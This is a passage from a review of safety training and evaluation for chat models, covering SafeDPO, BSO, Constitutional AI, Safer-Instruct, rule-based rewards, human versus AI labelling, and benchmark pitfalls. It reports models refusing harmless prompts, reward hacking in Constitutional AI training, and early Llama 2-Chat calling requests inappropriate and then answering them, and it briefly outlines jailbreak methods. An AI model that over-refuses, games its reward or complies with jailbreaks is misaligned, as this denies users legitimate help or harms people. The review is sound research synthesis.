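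A fairer comparison uses only prompts where both models gave a safe answer. On those prompts, GPT-5.1 rated SafeDPO's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's 59.7% of the time. This suggests that SafeDPO phrases or develops safe answers better, but no human raters repeated the comparison.

### BSO and the dispute over the margin

In *BSO*, Nguyen and colleagues criticise SafeDPO's margin as a heuristic. Kim and colleagues proved that the margin leaves the ideal policy unchanged, but they did not derive it from the objective. Nguyen and colleagues show that it follows naturally if an unsafe answer loses a finite penalty κ instead of an infinite one. The reward becomes r − κh, and the best policy satisfies

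$$\beta(u_w-u_l) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \kappa(h_w-h_l)$$

Moving the penalty to the other side gives the difference in helpfulness. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability that labellers find y_w more helpful is then

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u_w-u_l) - \kappa(h_l-h_w)\big)$$

The negative log of this is SafeDPO's loss with Δ = κ. The margin accounts for the labellers having judged only helpfulness, while the policy must also be safe.

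BSO, short for Bregman safety optimisation, generalises the idea. For each pair, the labels imply a ratio between the probability that labellers would prefer the rejected answer and the probability that they would prefer the chosen one. The policy implies a ratio of its own:

$$q = \exp\big(-\beta(u_w-u_l) + \kappa(h_l-h_w)\big)$$

If the two ratios match for every pair, the policy is the ideal one for the penalised reward. Nguyen and colleagues call this density ratio matching. They measure the mismatch with Bregman divergences, a family of distance measures built from convex functions. With enough data and a flexible enough model, all of them lead to the same policy, but each weights the training pairs differently.

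SafeDPO corresponds to a logistic version, in which a pair has weight q/(1 + q). This is 0.5 when q = 1 and can never exceed 1. The version that Nguyen and colleagues prefer uses

$$W(q) = \frac{q^{1+a}+q^{-a}}{4}$$

This weight also starts at 0.5 when q = 1, but it keeps growing as q increases. With a = 0.2 and q = 10, it is 4.1, compared with 0.91 in SafeDPO. Training therefore gives much more weight to pairs in which the safe answer is not yet far enough ahead of the unsafe one.

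The derivation is an improvement in theory, but the practical method still contains a heuristic. A very large penalty makes training numerically unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues swap and discard pairs as SafeDPO does, then train with a moderate κ. The derivation assumes that the order of each pair records which answer labellers found more helpful, but this is no longer true after a swap. BSO's derivation therefore explains the margin better on the original pairs than on the edited pairs that both methods use.

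The recommended settings also seem extreme. With κ = 30 and a = 0.2, the formula gives a pair with a safe winner and an unsafe loser a weight of about 10¹⁵ at the start of training. The team limited the overall size of each update, which must be a large part of why training stays stable. If their code follows the formula literally, such a pair would overwhelm any pairs of safe answers in the same batch. Nguyen and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on these settings. Helpfulness and harmlessness both fell sharply when a reached 0.6, and penalties of 40 or more reduced harmlessness.

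BSO scored higher than SFT, Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO for both helpfulness and harmless ratio in tests on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with two small models, Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). The lead was larger on the Qwen model. With DeepSeek-V4 as the judge, BSO also ranked first for helpfulness and harmlessness on the Llama model.

These results make BSO a promising alternative to SafeDPO but do not show that it is better. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger safety training can cause over-refusal but did not measure it in their experiments. SafeDPO's main weakness was its needless refusals on XSTest, and a method that gives even more weight to pairs with an unsafe loser could easily make that problem worse.

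## Ranking by people and ranking by AI models

Every method described so far relies on someone's judgement of which answers are better or safer. SafeDPO is especially sensitive to mistakes, because a single wrong safety label can reverse the ranking of a pair.

The argument for human rankers is that a chat model should serve people's values, and people are the direct source of those values. An AI ranker can only apply what it learned from training text or instructions. But *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that human feedback makes a model safer only if raters recognise a good answer and the reward model reflects their choices.

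One argument for AI rankers is cost. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) cites a comparison by Lee and colleagues in which AI feedback cost a tenth as much as human feedback. An AI model can also apply the same written principles to hundreds of thousands of answers, and developers can change the principles without paying people to relabel everything. Workers also read less abusive text when AI models do the ranking.

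### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic kept human rankings for helpfulness but used AI rankings for harmlessness. People gave their guidance on harmlessness through short lists of written principles, called the "constitution", and a few worked examples.

Training began with a model that had been trained only to be helpful and that readily answered harmful requests. The researchers gave it such a request, then asked it to criticise its own answer against a principle and rewrite it. In one example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. The model first recommended taking small items at a busy time of day. Its first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. Later rounds changed little, and in the fourth critique the model wrote that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the user had not mentioned children.

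The team ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, about three quarters of them written by a model, and drew a principle at random from a list of 16 for each round. It then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers. Reward models trained on human preferences scored each revision as more harmless but less helpful than the one before. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when the team skipped them and asked for a revision directly. The critiques therefore give only a rough idea of why the answers improved.

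In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received both answers as options A and B, together with a principle for choosing the less harmful one. If p is the probability that the feedback model gave to A, and Δ is A's reward minus B's, the loss for training the reward model on that pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

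With p = 0.8, the loss is lowest when A scores 1.39 points higher than B. If p were rounded up to 1, a wider gap would always reduce the loss. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the unrounded probabilities. They also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, but this produced probabilities close to 0 or 1. Restricting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 prevented extreme responses, because the target gap could not exceed 0.41 points.

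The training data for a single reward model combined the AI comparisons, one for each harmful prompt, with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as in ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers conversed with 24 versions of the resulting models and made 8,135 harmlessness comparisons. They judged the models trained with AI feedback significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels. Bai and colleagues also found that the new models were almost never evasive and usually explained their objections to a harmful request.

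This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranker. Anthropic told the evaluators to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels came from its earlier project, in which workers received no such instruction and often rewarded evasion. Human labels collected under the new instruction might also have produced a less evasive model. The experiment therefore shows that AI feedback can replace human harmlessness labels, but not that an AI model ranks better than people with equally good instructions.

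AI feedback did not prevent reward hacking. With too much training, the models became harsh towards users or added stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and thought the answers improved, but gave no figures. With human labels, the same correction could have required collecting new data. The method still takes its values from people, but only from the few who write the principles. Bai and colleagues chose these principles somewhat ad hoc and wanted a larger group to rewrite them.

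### Safer-Instruct

Safety training needs harmful answers to mark as rejected, and a well-behaved AI model will often refuse to write them. *SAFER-INSTRUCT* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023) avoided this problem by starting from harmful text that people had already written. Its sources included hate speech datasets, posts about self-harm, sexual stories and a Reddit forum for illegal tips.

Shi and colleagues needed a prompt to go with each text. SFT normally maximises P(y | x), the probability of an answer given its prompt. To generate the prompts, they reversed the order of prompts and answers in a set of ChatGPT conversations and trained Meta's LLaMA to maximise P(x | y). Given a hateful post, for instance, the reversed model writes a request that could have produced it. The post becomes the rejected answer, and GPT-4 writes the chosen one. In a second version of the dataset, every chosen answer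 is the same one-line refusal.

GPT-4 also filtered the data, discarding prompts it considered safe to answer and then any of its own answers that it judged bad. About 46% of the 22,217 original texts remained, but only 28% of those about self-harm. One of the researchers checked 200 of the final 10,254 examples and found that 96% were valid in every respect.

The team then trained Alpaca with SFT and DPO on 9,000 pairs, half about safety and half about helpfulness. In the helpfulness pairs, the chosen answer came from Alpaca's training data and the rejected one was a reply to some unrelated harmful prompt, often a refusal. For comparison, the team trained another copy of Alpaca in the same way on 9,000 of Anthropic's human-labelled pairs, and also tested Beaver, the model trained with Safe RLHF. These are the percentages of answers that GPT-4 judged safe on 300 prompts from each source:

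| Model | Anthropic prompts | BeaverTails prompts | Safer-Instruct prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 48.0 | 53.0 | 17.7 | 39.6 |
| Alpaca, Anthropic's human labels | 86.0 | 81.7 | 47.7 | 71.8 |
| Beaver | 96.3 | 87.7 | 25.7 | 69.9 |
| Alpaca, Safer-Instruct with GPT-4's answers | 94.7 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 85.9 |
| Alpaca, Safer-Instruct with one fixed refusal | 94.7 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 95.0 |
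| GPT-4 | 99.3 | 100 | 59.7 | 86.3 |

Most of Safer-Instruct's large lead over Beaver in the averages comes from Safer-Instruct's own test prompts. On the other two sets, Beaver averages 92.0%, and the model trained on GPT-4's answers averages 92.4%. Safer-Instruct's lead over Anthropic's human labels is more convincing, since it appears on all three sets and persists when Claude 3 is the judge. But that lead may have little to do with who chose the better answer. Safer-Instruct pairs a real piece of harmful writing with a refusal or a careful reply, whereas many of Anthropic's pairs contain two acceptable answers.

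The safest model in the Alpaca family was trained on a single stock refusal. Shi and colleagues found no loss of quality in general conversation, but they did not measure how often the model refused harmless prompts that look dangerous. GPT-4 had flagged the Safer-Instruct prompts as unsafe to answer during filtering, yet it gave unsafe answers to about 40% of those in the test set. A model can apparently identify dangerous requests more reliably than it refuses them, which is encouraging for using AI models as rankers.

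### Rule-based rewards

In an OpenAI experiment, some annotators ranked answers about self-harm higher if the answers gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users outside the US. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) use this case in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* to argue that instructions should be more detailed than "choose the less harmful answer" and should be given to an AI model.

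Their method breaks the instructions into propositions, which are simple true-or-false statements about an answer. These include whether the answer clearly declines the request, contains a short apology, judges the user, or complies with at least part of the request. Rules then define a good answer for each type of request. A request for criminal advice should get a brief apology and refusal, someone who mentions self-harm should get a more sympathetic reply, and a harmless question about a sensitive topic should get a full answer.

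A grader model estimates the probability φ_i that each proposition is true. The total reward adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

To choose the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers to each prompt. For a criminal request, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a harmful answer. They used the rules to rank the four answers, then set the weights to minimise a hinge penalty like SLiC-HF's. For each pair, the penalty is the amount by which the better answer's total reward falls short of a one-point lead over the other's.

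Suppose the spyware answer has a helpfulness reward of 2 and the one-sentence refusal has a reward of 0. Without the rules, the loss is 3. Now suppose "declines the request" has a weight of 2, "complies" has a weight of −2, and the grader assigns a probability of 0.95 to each true proposition and 0.05 to each false one. The spyware answer's total drops to 0.2 and the refusal's rises to 1.8, so the loss is zero. A laptop can fit the weights in minutes because there are only about 20 for each type of request.

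The policy trains directly on this total with PPO. No second reward model has to learn the safety rules from examples, so there is one fewer step at which the rules can be lost.

Mu and colleagues compared three large models. One learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from safety rankings by human annotators with several months' experience of similar work. The third used the rules. Researchers on the team judged the replies to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written which reply. The last column shows how often Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, classified the answers to 790 unsafe prompts from real users as safe.

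| Training | No unsafe content, human evaluation | Harmless requests answered, human evaluation | F1 score | Safe answers, Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| With human safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

Mu and colleagues emphasise that the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the first two columns, is highest for the rules. But the model trained on human rankings was safer, and gave about a quarter as many unsafe answers by Llama Guard 2's count. The helpfulness-only model also has a higher F1 score than the human-trained one, although it was much less safe on real users' prompts. F1 gives equal weight to avoiding harm and avoiding needless refusals, which would be the wrong balance if the harm were severe enough.

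The human data's main fault was that it had too few examples of refusals ranked low for harmless requests. Only a third of the harmless training prompts came with one, so the reward model didn't learn well enough that refusing them was a mistake. After the first training run, the chat model refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The team added more of these low-ranked refusals and retrained, and the table shows the corrected model. The annotators may have ranked every answer correctly and still produced data that trained the model to refuse too often. Rule-based rewards are less vulnerable to this problem because the grader checks each new answer during training, including needless refusals.

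Mu and colleagues also added the rules to the reward model trained on human rankings. As a result, the share of harmless requests that a smaller policy answered rose by 16 percentage points.

The researchers still had to label 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The method also needed a strong grader. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged the propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%. With weaker graders, the trained policy stayed about as safe but refused more harmless requests.

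The people who write the rules also decide much of the outcome, so two AI rankers can disagree even when both apply their instructions perfectly. Under OpenAI's experimental rules for criminal requests, the one-sentence refusal of the spyware request is close to ideal, and the longer reply that warns the user and suggests an honest conversation would probably lose points. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that explains its objections, so their principles would probably favour the longer reply.

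### Can reward models recognise safer training data?

Constitutional AI and ordinary RLHF both train a reward model on the original judgements. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether five open reward models could identify data that keeps a chat model safe.

Li and colleagues took harmless questions and answers about medicine, programming and science, and had an AI model rewrite the answers as structured lists without changing their meaning. They then fine-tuned three safety-trained chat models on the original answers and, separately, on the reformatted ones. They tested each fine-tuned model with 5,000 harmful questions disguised by jailbreaking techniques. Reformatting lowered the attack success rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3, it fell from 95.8% to 70.3% with the medical data, from 73.4% to 36.7% with the programming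 data and from 57.3% to 32.2% with the science data.

A reward model that could predict this effect would usually score the reformatted answer higher. The table shows how often each one did:

| Reward model | Medicine | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyworkGemma | 40.5% | 18.8% | 47.8% |
| SkyworkLlama | 37.4% | 39.1% | 58.6% |
| URM | 14.0% | 8.4% | 36.4% |
| QRM | 22.3% | 11.9% | 53.7% |
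| InternLM2 | 92.5% | 96.6% | 48.8% |

Four of the five reward models usually scored the original medical and programming answers higher, although training on those answers left the chat models easier to attack. A high reward for an answer is therefore poor evidence that training on it will keep a model safe. The experiment doesn't support Li and colleagues' broader conclusion that reward models cannot reliably identify the answers people prefer. Both versions of each answer were harmless, no person ranked them, and a human reader could hardly have guessed that a list would make a model harder to jailbreak.

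Another test gave a more favourable result. For each reward model, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 on the 4,000 medical examples it scored highest and another on the 4,000 it scored lowest. The high-scoring set always produced the safer model, although the examples in that set differed between reward models. The study did not test AI rankers that generate a written verdict, such as the feedback model in Constitutional AI, so it tests learned scores more than AI judgement in general.

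### Disagreement among people

Human rankers have a different weakness, which is that they can disagree about what is safe. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes an exchange in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will wait for the user's return. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the exchange unsafe and 35 called it safe. 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called it unsafe, though each group had only about two dozen people.

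Some of these differences arise because one rater knows something the others don't. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a study of Llama 2's safety training, describes an answer saying that someone called Tanaka was too busy with his job as a ninja to travel. An annotator with an East Asian background marked it as harmful, while a North African annotator did not. A majority vote can overrule the only rater who noticed the problem.

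However, demographic differences do not explain most disagreements between raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) examined a safety dataset with 123 ratings for each item. Agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the raters' demographics predicted little of the variation. Better instructions can reduce disagreement. The Llama 2 annotators disagreed on about 8% of one model's answers before they received written guidelines and about 3% afterwards, although practice may also have helped.

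*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI feedback as consistent but biased. Repeated labelling reduces noise. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. Asking an AI model the same question five times does not help if it makes the same mistake every time. But people share biases too. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasiveness, and OpenAI's annotators favoured the US hotline. More labels from the same people under the same instructions would have repeated both mistakes.

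### Human and AI labels side by side

Several studies from 2026 compare the two kinds of label directly. Some report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If raters agree 85% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, κ is 0.70.

*Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two AI models with three people on 80 samples. Kappa between the AI models and the people was 0.74 for final answers, and the AI models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) found a kappa of 0.71 between an AI judge and six annotators on 90 answers, close to the level of agreement among people. *IndicSafe* (2026) found a kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and bilingual annotators on 3,000 answers, mostly in South Asian languages. Many of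 the disagreements were over borderline cases. In *BabelSafe* (2026), people checked AI-generated safety labels in 13 language settings and agreed with 81.6% of them.

The direction of an AI model's labelling errors can matter more than their number. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared AI and human labels on 900 generated texts. The labels matched 87.6% of the time. In 58 of the mismatches, the AI model labelled a text as hateful when people had not, and in 19 it did the opposite. A chat model trained on such labels could learn to avoid harmless text.

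These five studies compare labels, and none compares two models that differ only in whether people or an AI model labelled their training data. Lee and colleagues published that comparison in 2024. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training*, people rated the answers of the model trained with AI feedback as more harmless, and had no significant preference between the two models' summaries or helpful replies. This is better evidence for AI rankers than a high kappa, but the models are now old.

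Developers can also combine human and AI rankings. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a team that labelled preference pairs with many AI models, at first including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models followed nearly the same guidelines as the team's human annotators and saw up to eight labelled examples before judging each pair. The pairs covered general preferences, not only safety. The papers from OpenAI and Anthropic do not establish who or what ranks the training data for the companies' current models.

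## How to compare safety-trained models fairly

Many comparisons in the previous sections involve models that differ in several ways. The SafeDPO team, for instance, trained most of its models itself but tested SACPO using the model its developers had released. The Safer-Instruct team compared its own version of Alpaca with Beaver, whose developers had used different data and a different training method. Such comparisons can show which finished model is safer, but not which training objective makes models safer, because the objective is only one of the differences.

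A company choosing a chat model for its website only needs to compare finished models. It should test each one as customers will use it, with the filters, sampling settings and system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) that the company plans to use. If one model is safer because its developer started from a better base model, the company still benefits.

A fair test of whether SafeDPO's loss is better than DPO's requires both training runs to use the same base model, SFT, data and tuning effort.

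A comparison can be unfair even when the methods use the same data. SafeDPO uses a safety label on every answer and ordinary DPO ignores those labels, so if SafeDPO does better, the labels may be the reason. The SafeDPO paper partly addresses this by also training DPO on pairs from which the unsafe winners were removed. PPO is different because it also trains on new answers that it generates itself. Since this is the main thing that distinguishes PPO, it makes more sense to allow those answers and report the extra computing than to exclude them.

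### Identical settings and equal tuning

The same setting can have different effects in two losses, so giving every method identical settings can be unfair. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each token in a 100-token chosen answer by 0.1 and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. DPO sums over the tokens, so with β = 0.1 its score for the pair rises by 1, and the weight on that pair's gradient falls from 0.50 of its maximum to 0.27. SimPO averages over the tokens, so with the same β and no margin its score rises by only 0.01, and the weight stays at 0.50. Identical settings favour whichever method they happen to suit, which is often the one the researchers know best.

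The alternative is an equal tuning budget, where each method gets the same number of trial runs and the researchers compare the best version of each. This favours methods with few settings. Ten trials can cover one setting thoroughly, but a method with four settings needs sixteen trials just to try two values of each in every combination.

Giving each method the same computing time, rather than the same number of runs, favours methods with short runs. By the SafeDPO team's timings, one run of Safe RLHF takes as long as 25 runs of SafeDPO. This advantage matters to a developer with limited hardware and belongs in the comparison, but it distracts from the question of which objective produces the safer model when both work well. The most informative report states how many runs and hours each method was given. It also shows the results of every trial, not only the best, because a method that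 works in nine trials out of ten is a better choice than one that gets the best result once and fails in the other nine.

Tuning can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose twenty trial runs all have a true harmful rate of 4%, and a researcher tests each on 400 prompts. Chance moves each measured rate by about one percentage point. If those errors are independent, the best of the twenty will show a rate of about 2.2%, although it is no safer than the others. Researchers can avoid this by choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another.

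### Llama 2 and its rivals

Meta's human safety evaluation of Llama 2-Chat compares finished models carefully but leaves many questions unanswered. Touvron and colleagues collected about 2,000 prompts meant to draw unsafe answers, including 1,351 single messages and 623 longer conversations. The prompts covered crime, hateful or harmful behaviour, and advice that calls for a qualified professional. Some were plainly hostile, while others came from people with a legitimate need, such as a demolition worker asking about dynamite.

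Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a majority decided whether it broke the rules:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | No violation, very helpful |
| 4 | No violation, minor other faults |
| 3 | No violation, but unhelpful or with other major faults |
| 2 | Mild or moderate violation |
| 1 | Severe violation |

Llama 2-Chat's violation rates were similar to or lower than those of the other models. ChatGPT and Falcon had the next lowest rates, followed by MPT and Vicuna. Falcon, MPT and Vicuna are open models. Longer conversations generally led to more violations than single messages. Llama 2-Chat did relatively badly on professional advice, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer.

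The scale was a good choice because it also reflects helpfulness, which a violation rate does not measure. Falcon usually answered in one or two sentences, which left little room for harmful content or for help. Its violation rate was close to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model, but Falcon received many 3s and its mean score was much lower.

Touvron and colleagues say that their prompts could not cover everything and that both the guidelines and the raters were subjective. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 on a standard scale. It was lower in batches where the models broke the rules often, so the scores are least certain for the models that did worst. The team also says that its content standards were probably biased towards Llama 2-Chat. This limit matters most for the ranking, because a rival model would have lost marks for following different but equally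 sensible rules.

System prompts are another possible source of bias. In Meta's separate comparison of helpfulness, Llama 2-Chat, ChatGPT and Falcon all received a long system prompt with instructions to be safe and a list of content to avoid. MPT and Vicuna received short ones that did not mention safety. If the same prompts preceded the safety questions, those two models lacked a safety instruction that the other models had. The effect of a system prompt can be considerable, since removing ChatGPT's in the helpfulness comparison raised the largest Llama 2-Chat's win rate against it from 36% to 44%.

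The evaluation is good evidence that Llama 2-Chat seldom broke Meta's rules on these prompts, and weaker evidence that it was safer than ChatGPT. It doesn't test whether RLHF is a better way to make a model safe, because the models differed in base model, size and training data.

### What the standard prompt sets measure

Most comparisons use public prompt sets instead of collecting 2,000 prompts by hand. HarmBench's standard text set has 400 harmful requests: 100 about copyright, 67 about cybercrime, 65 each about other illegal acts and misinformation, 56 about chemical and biological harm, 25 about harassment and 22 about general harm. Results by category are much more useful than the total, because a model that recites song lyrics but refuses everything else could have a harmful rate of 25%, while one that helps only with chemical and biological requests, but with all of them, would have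 a rate of 14%.

Researchers can send these harmful requests unchanged or modify them with attacks. A common attack uses a template written by people, such as a story in which the model plays a character without rules. In others, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target model complies, or an algorithm searches for a string of tokens that makes it comply. A low rate of harmful responses to plain requests is weak evidence of how a model will respond to any of these attacks.

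HarmBench cannot detect over-refusal, because every request in it is harmful. XSTest, which the SafeDPO team used, includes 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous. OR-Bench serves the same purpose with a much larger collection. Testing only with ordinary questions can miss over-refusal. When trained with the most safety data, Llama 2-Chat wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in Meta's helpfulness tests, but 27% of 210 harmless prompts with alarming words in them, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas crack".

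### The wording of the judge's instructions

A language model usually decides which answers count as harmful, following written instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much the wording of those instructions matters. Six models each answered all 400 HarmBench prompts once at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4-6 then judged the same answers once under each of twelve versions of the instructions.

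All twelve used the same definition of harm, which was specific, actionable information that would enable the behaviour in question. Half told the judge to break each answer into separate claims and check them one by one, and half asked for one overall verdict. Half gave the judge an expert persona, and half did not. That makes four combinations, and Zhang wrote three differently worded versions of each. The last column below shows the largest change between versions of the same combination, calculated from unrounded rates:

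| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest change from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

DeepSeek V3's harmful rate nearly tripled when the judge's instructions changed, even though the model's answers stayed the same. The planned differences between the instructions mattered less than the phrasing. Asking for an overall verdict instead of separate claims raised the average rate from 10.7% to 13.6%, and dropping the persona raised it from 11.4% to 12.9%. Within each combination of these choices, the third wording was nearly always the strictest. One of these third wordings called the judge a "seasoned content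 safety specialist", where another version had "senior AI safety evaluator". Few people would expect that change to matter much, and Zhang doesn't claim to know why it did.

Most of the variation in the total harmful rate came from copyright requests. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. Since they make up a quarter of the prompts, this changes the total by about ten points. Unlike a recipe for nerve gas, a long paraphrase of a novel is a borderline case.

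The order of the models was steadier than their rates. Changing the wording of the instructions often reversed small differences between models but left clear ones in place. On average, two versions of the instructions gave different orders for about one pair of models in fifteen. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all twelve versions. But GLM-5 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 4-6 under two versions, tied with it under one and looked less safe under nine. Zhang also resampled the 400 prompts 1,000 times to see how often at least two versions would order a pair differently. This happened with GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet in 83.6% of the resamples, with Kimi and Claude Sonnet in 67.9%, and with GPT-4.1 and Kimi in 55.8%. Zhang describes MiniMax M2's place as the safest model as stable, but its order with GPT-4.1 reversed in 51.5% of the resamples.

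No people labelled the answers, so the study can't show which wording is right. DeepSeek V3's true rate could be near 13%, near 37% or outside that range. The experiment also used only one prompt set and one judge, Claude Sonnet, which judged its own answers as well as the other models'.

In a smaller test, Zhang spread the twelve versions over three judge models. GLM-5, which judged all the answers under the strict third versions, gave an average harmful rate of 14.2%, compared with 7.9% from Claude Sonnet and 8.6% from MiniMax M2. GLM-5 looked harsher because of the wording of those versions. When Claude Sonnet used the same third versions in the main experiment, its average was about 17%.

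#### When a judge's errors reverse the order

A judge that errs equally on every model does limited damage. If h is a model's true harmful rate, s is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

$$h_{\text{measured}} = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful answers (s) and 2% of harmless ones (f). If two models' true rates of harmful answers are 3% and 5%, their measured rates are 4.6% and 6.4%, which are too high but in the right order. Now suppose the safer model writes long replies that explain why a request is dangerous, and the judge wrongly flags 4% of these as harmful. The safer model's measured rate rises to 6.6%, so it appears less safe than the other model. Different training objectives often produce different styles of refusal, so this can happen even when two models share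 a base model and data.

The only way to find such errors is to have people label some of each model's answers. Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, which tested 18 models with Bengali and English prompts. On a sample of 300 answers, kappa was 0.67 between their judge and the main annotator, and 0.59 between the two annotators. Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety classifier, agreed with the judge hardly better than chance (kappa 0.01). The definition of harm mattered even more than the judge. The overall harmful rate was 14.7% counting only fully harmful answers and 53.6% counting partly harmful ones too.

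### Random seeds and temperature

A chat model can refuse a request once and comply with the same request another time, because it picks each token partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. The seed is the number that starts the random process.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from HarmBench and a similar set, AdvBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows how many requests received more than one label across the five seeds:

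| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Across all twenty combinations of seed and temperature, 18% to 28% of the requests changed label, depending on the model. Many changed between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen merged those two labels, the average share of requests that changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

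The labels should not change between runs at temperature 0, but rounding differences in the hardware can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The judge also adds noise. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times, but the judge still labelled the copies differently for nine of those requests.

A single answer from Llama 3.1 matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. The overall harmful rate is steadier because changes on individual requests partly cancel out, but it still varies too much for close comparisons. Suppose 80 of 400 requests are borderline and each has an even chance of drawing a harmful answer. Repeating the test with new seeds would move the overall rate by up to about 2.2 points either way in 95% of cases. Taking five answers to each request would reduce this to about 1 point.

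Testing only at temperature 0 gives repeatable results but can miss the risk that a model will comply when a user repeats a request. Larsen looked at the 454 combinations of model and request that had produced full compliance at least once. For 69% of them, a user who kept asking could expect it within five attempts. However, the four models complied least often at temperature 1.0, possibly because their answers were becoming less coherent. Islam and colleagues cite an earlier study in which changing only settings such as temperature moved the safety rates of open models from near zero to over 95%. A fair comparison therefore needs the same settings for every model, and preferably more than one temperature.

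None of this measures the effect of the training seed, which changes the order of the training data and sometimes the answers that the policy samples. Measuring it requires training the model again. The SafeDPO team trained each method three times. With three runs, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, so the interval around Safe RLHF's mean helpfulness of 3.25 spans about 0.9 to 5.6. SafeDPO's mean of 4.38 is inside that interval, so three runs are too few to show that SafeDPO is more helpful, though it may well be.

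### Circular scores and leaked prompts

An evaluation is circular when the scorer was trained on data from the same source as the model it scores. Suppose some annotators mark an answer as safe whenever it opens with a warning. A policy trained on their labels may learn to give a warning followed by spyware instructions. Meta's testers found something like this in early versions of Llama 2-Chat, which would call a request inappropriate and then answer it. A cost model trained on the same annotators' labels would also rate such answers as safe, so the harmless ratio would rise even though the model was no safer.

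Several results in the previous sections were scored by a model connected to the training data. RRHF used one reward model both to rank the training answers and to score the results, and the cost model in the SafeDPO tests was trained on data related to the training set. The same problem arises when one language model writes the preferred answers and later judges the results, because it may favor its own style. Using a judge from another company helps, though two language models can miss the same problems. Labels from people who did not help make the training data are a stronger check.

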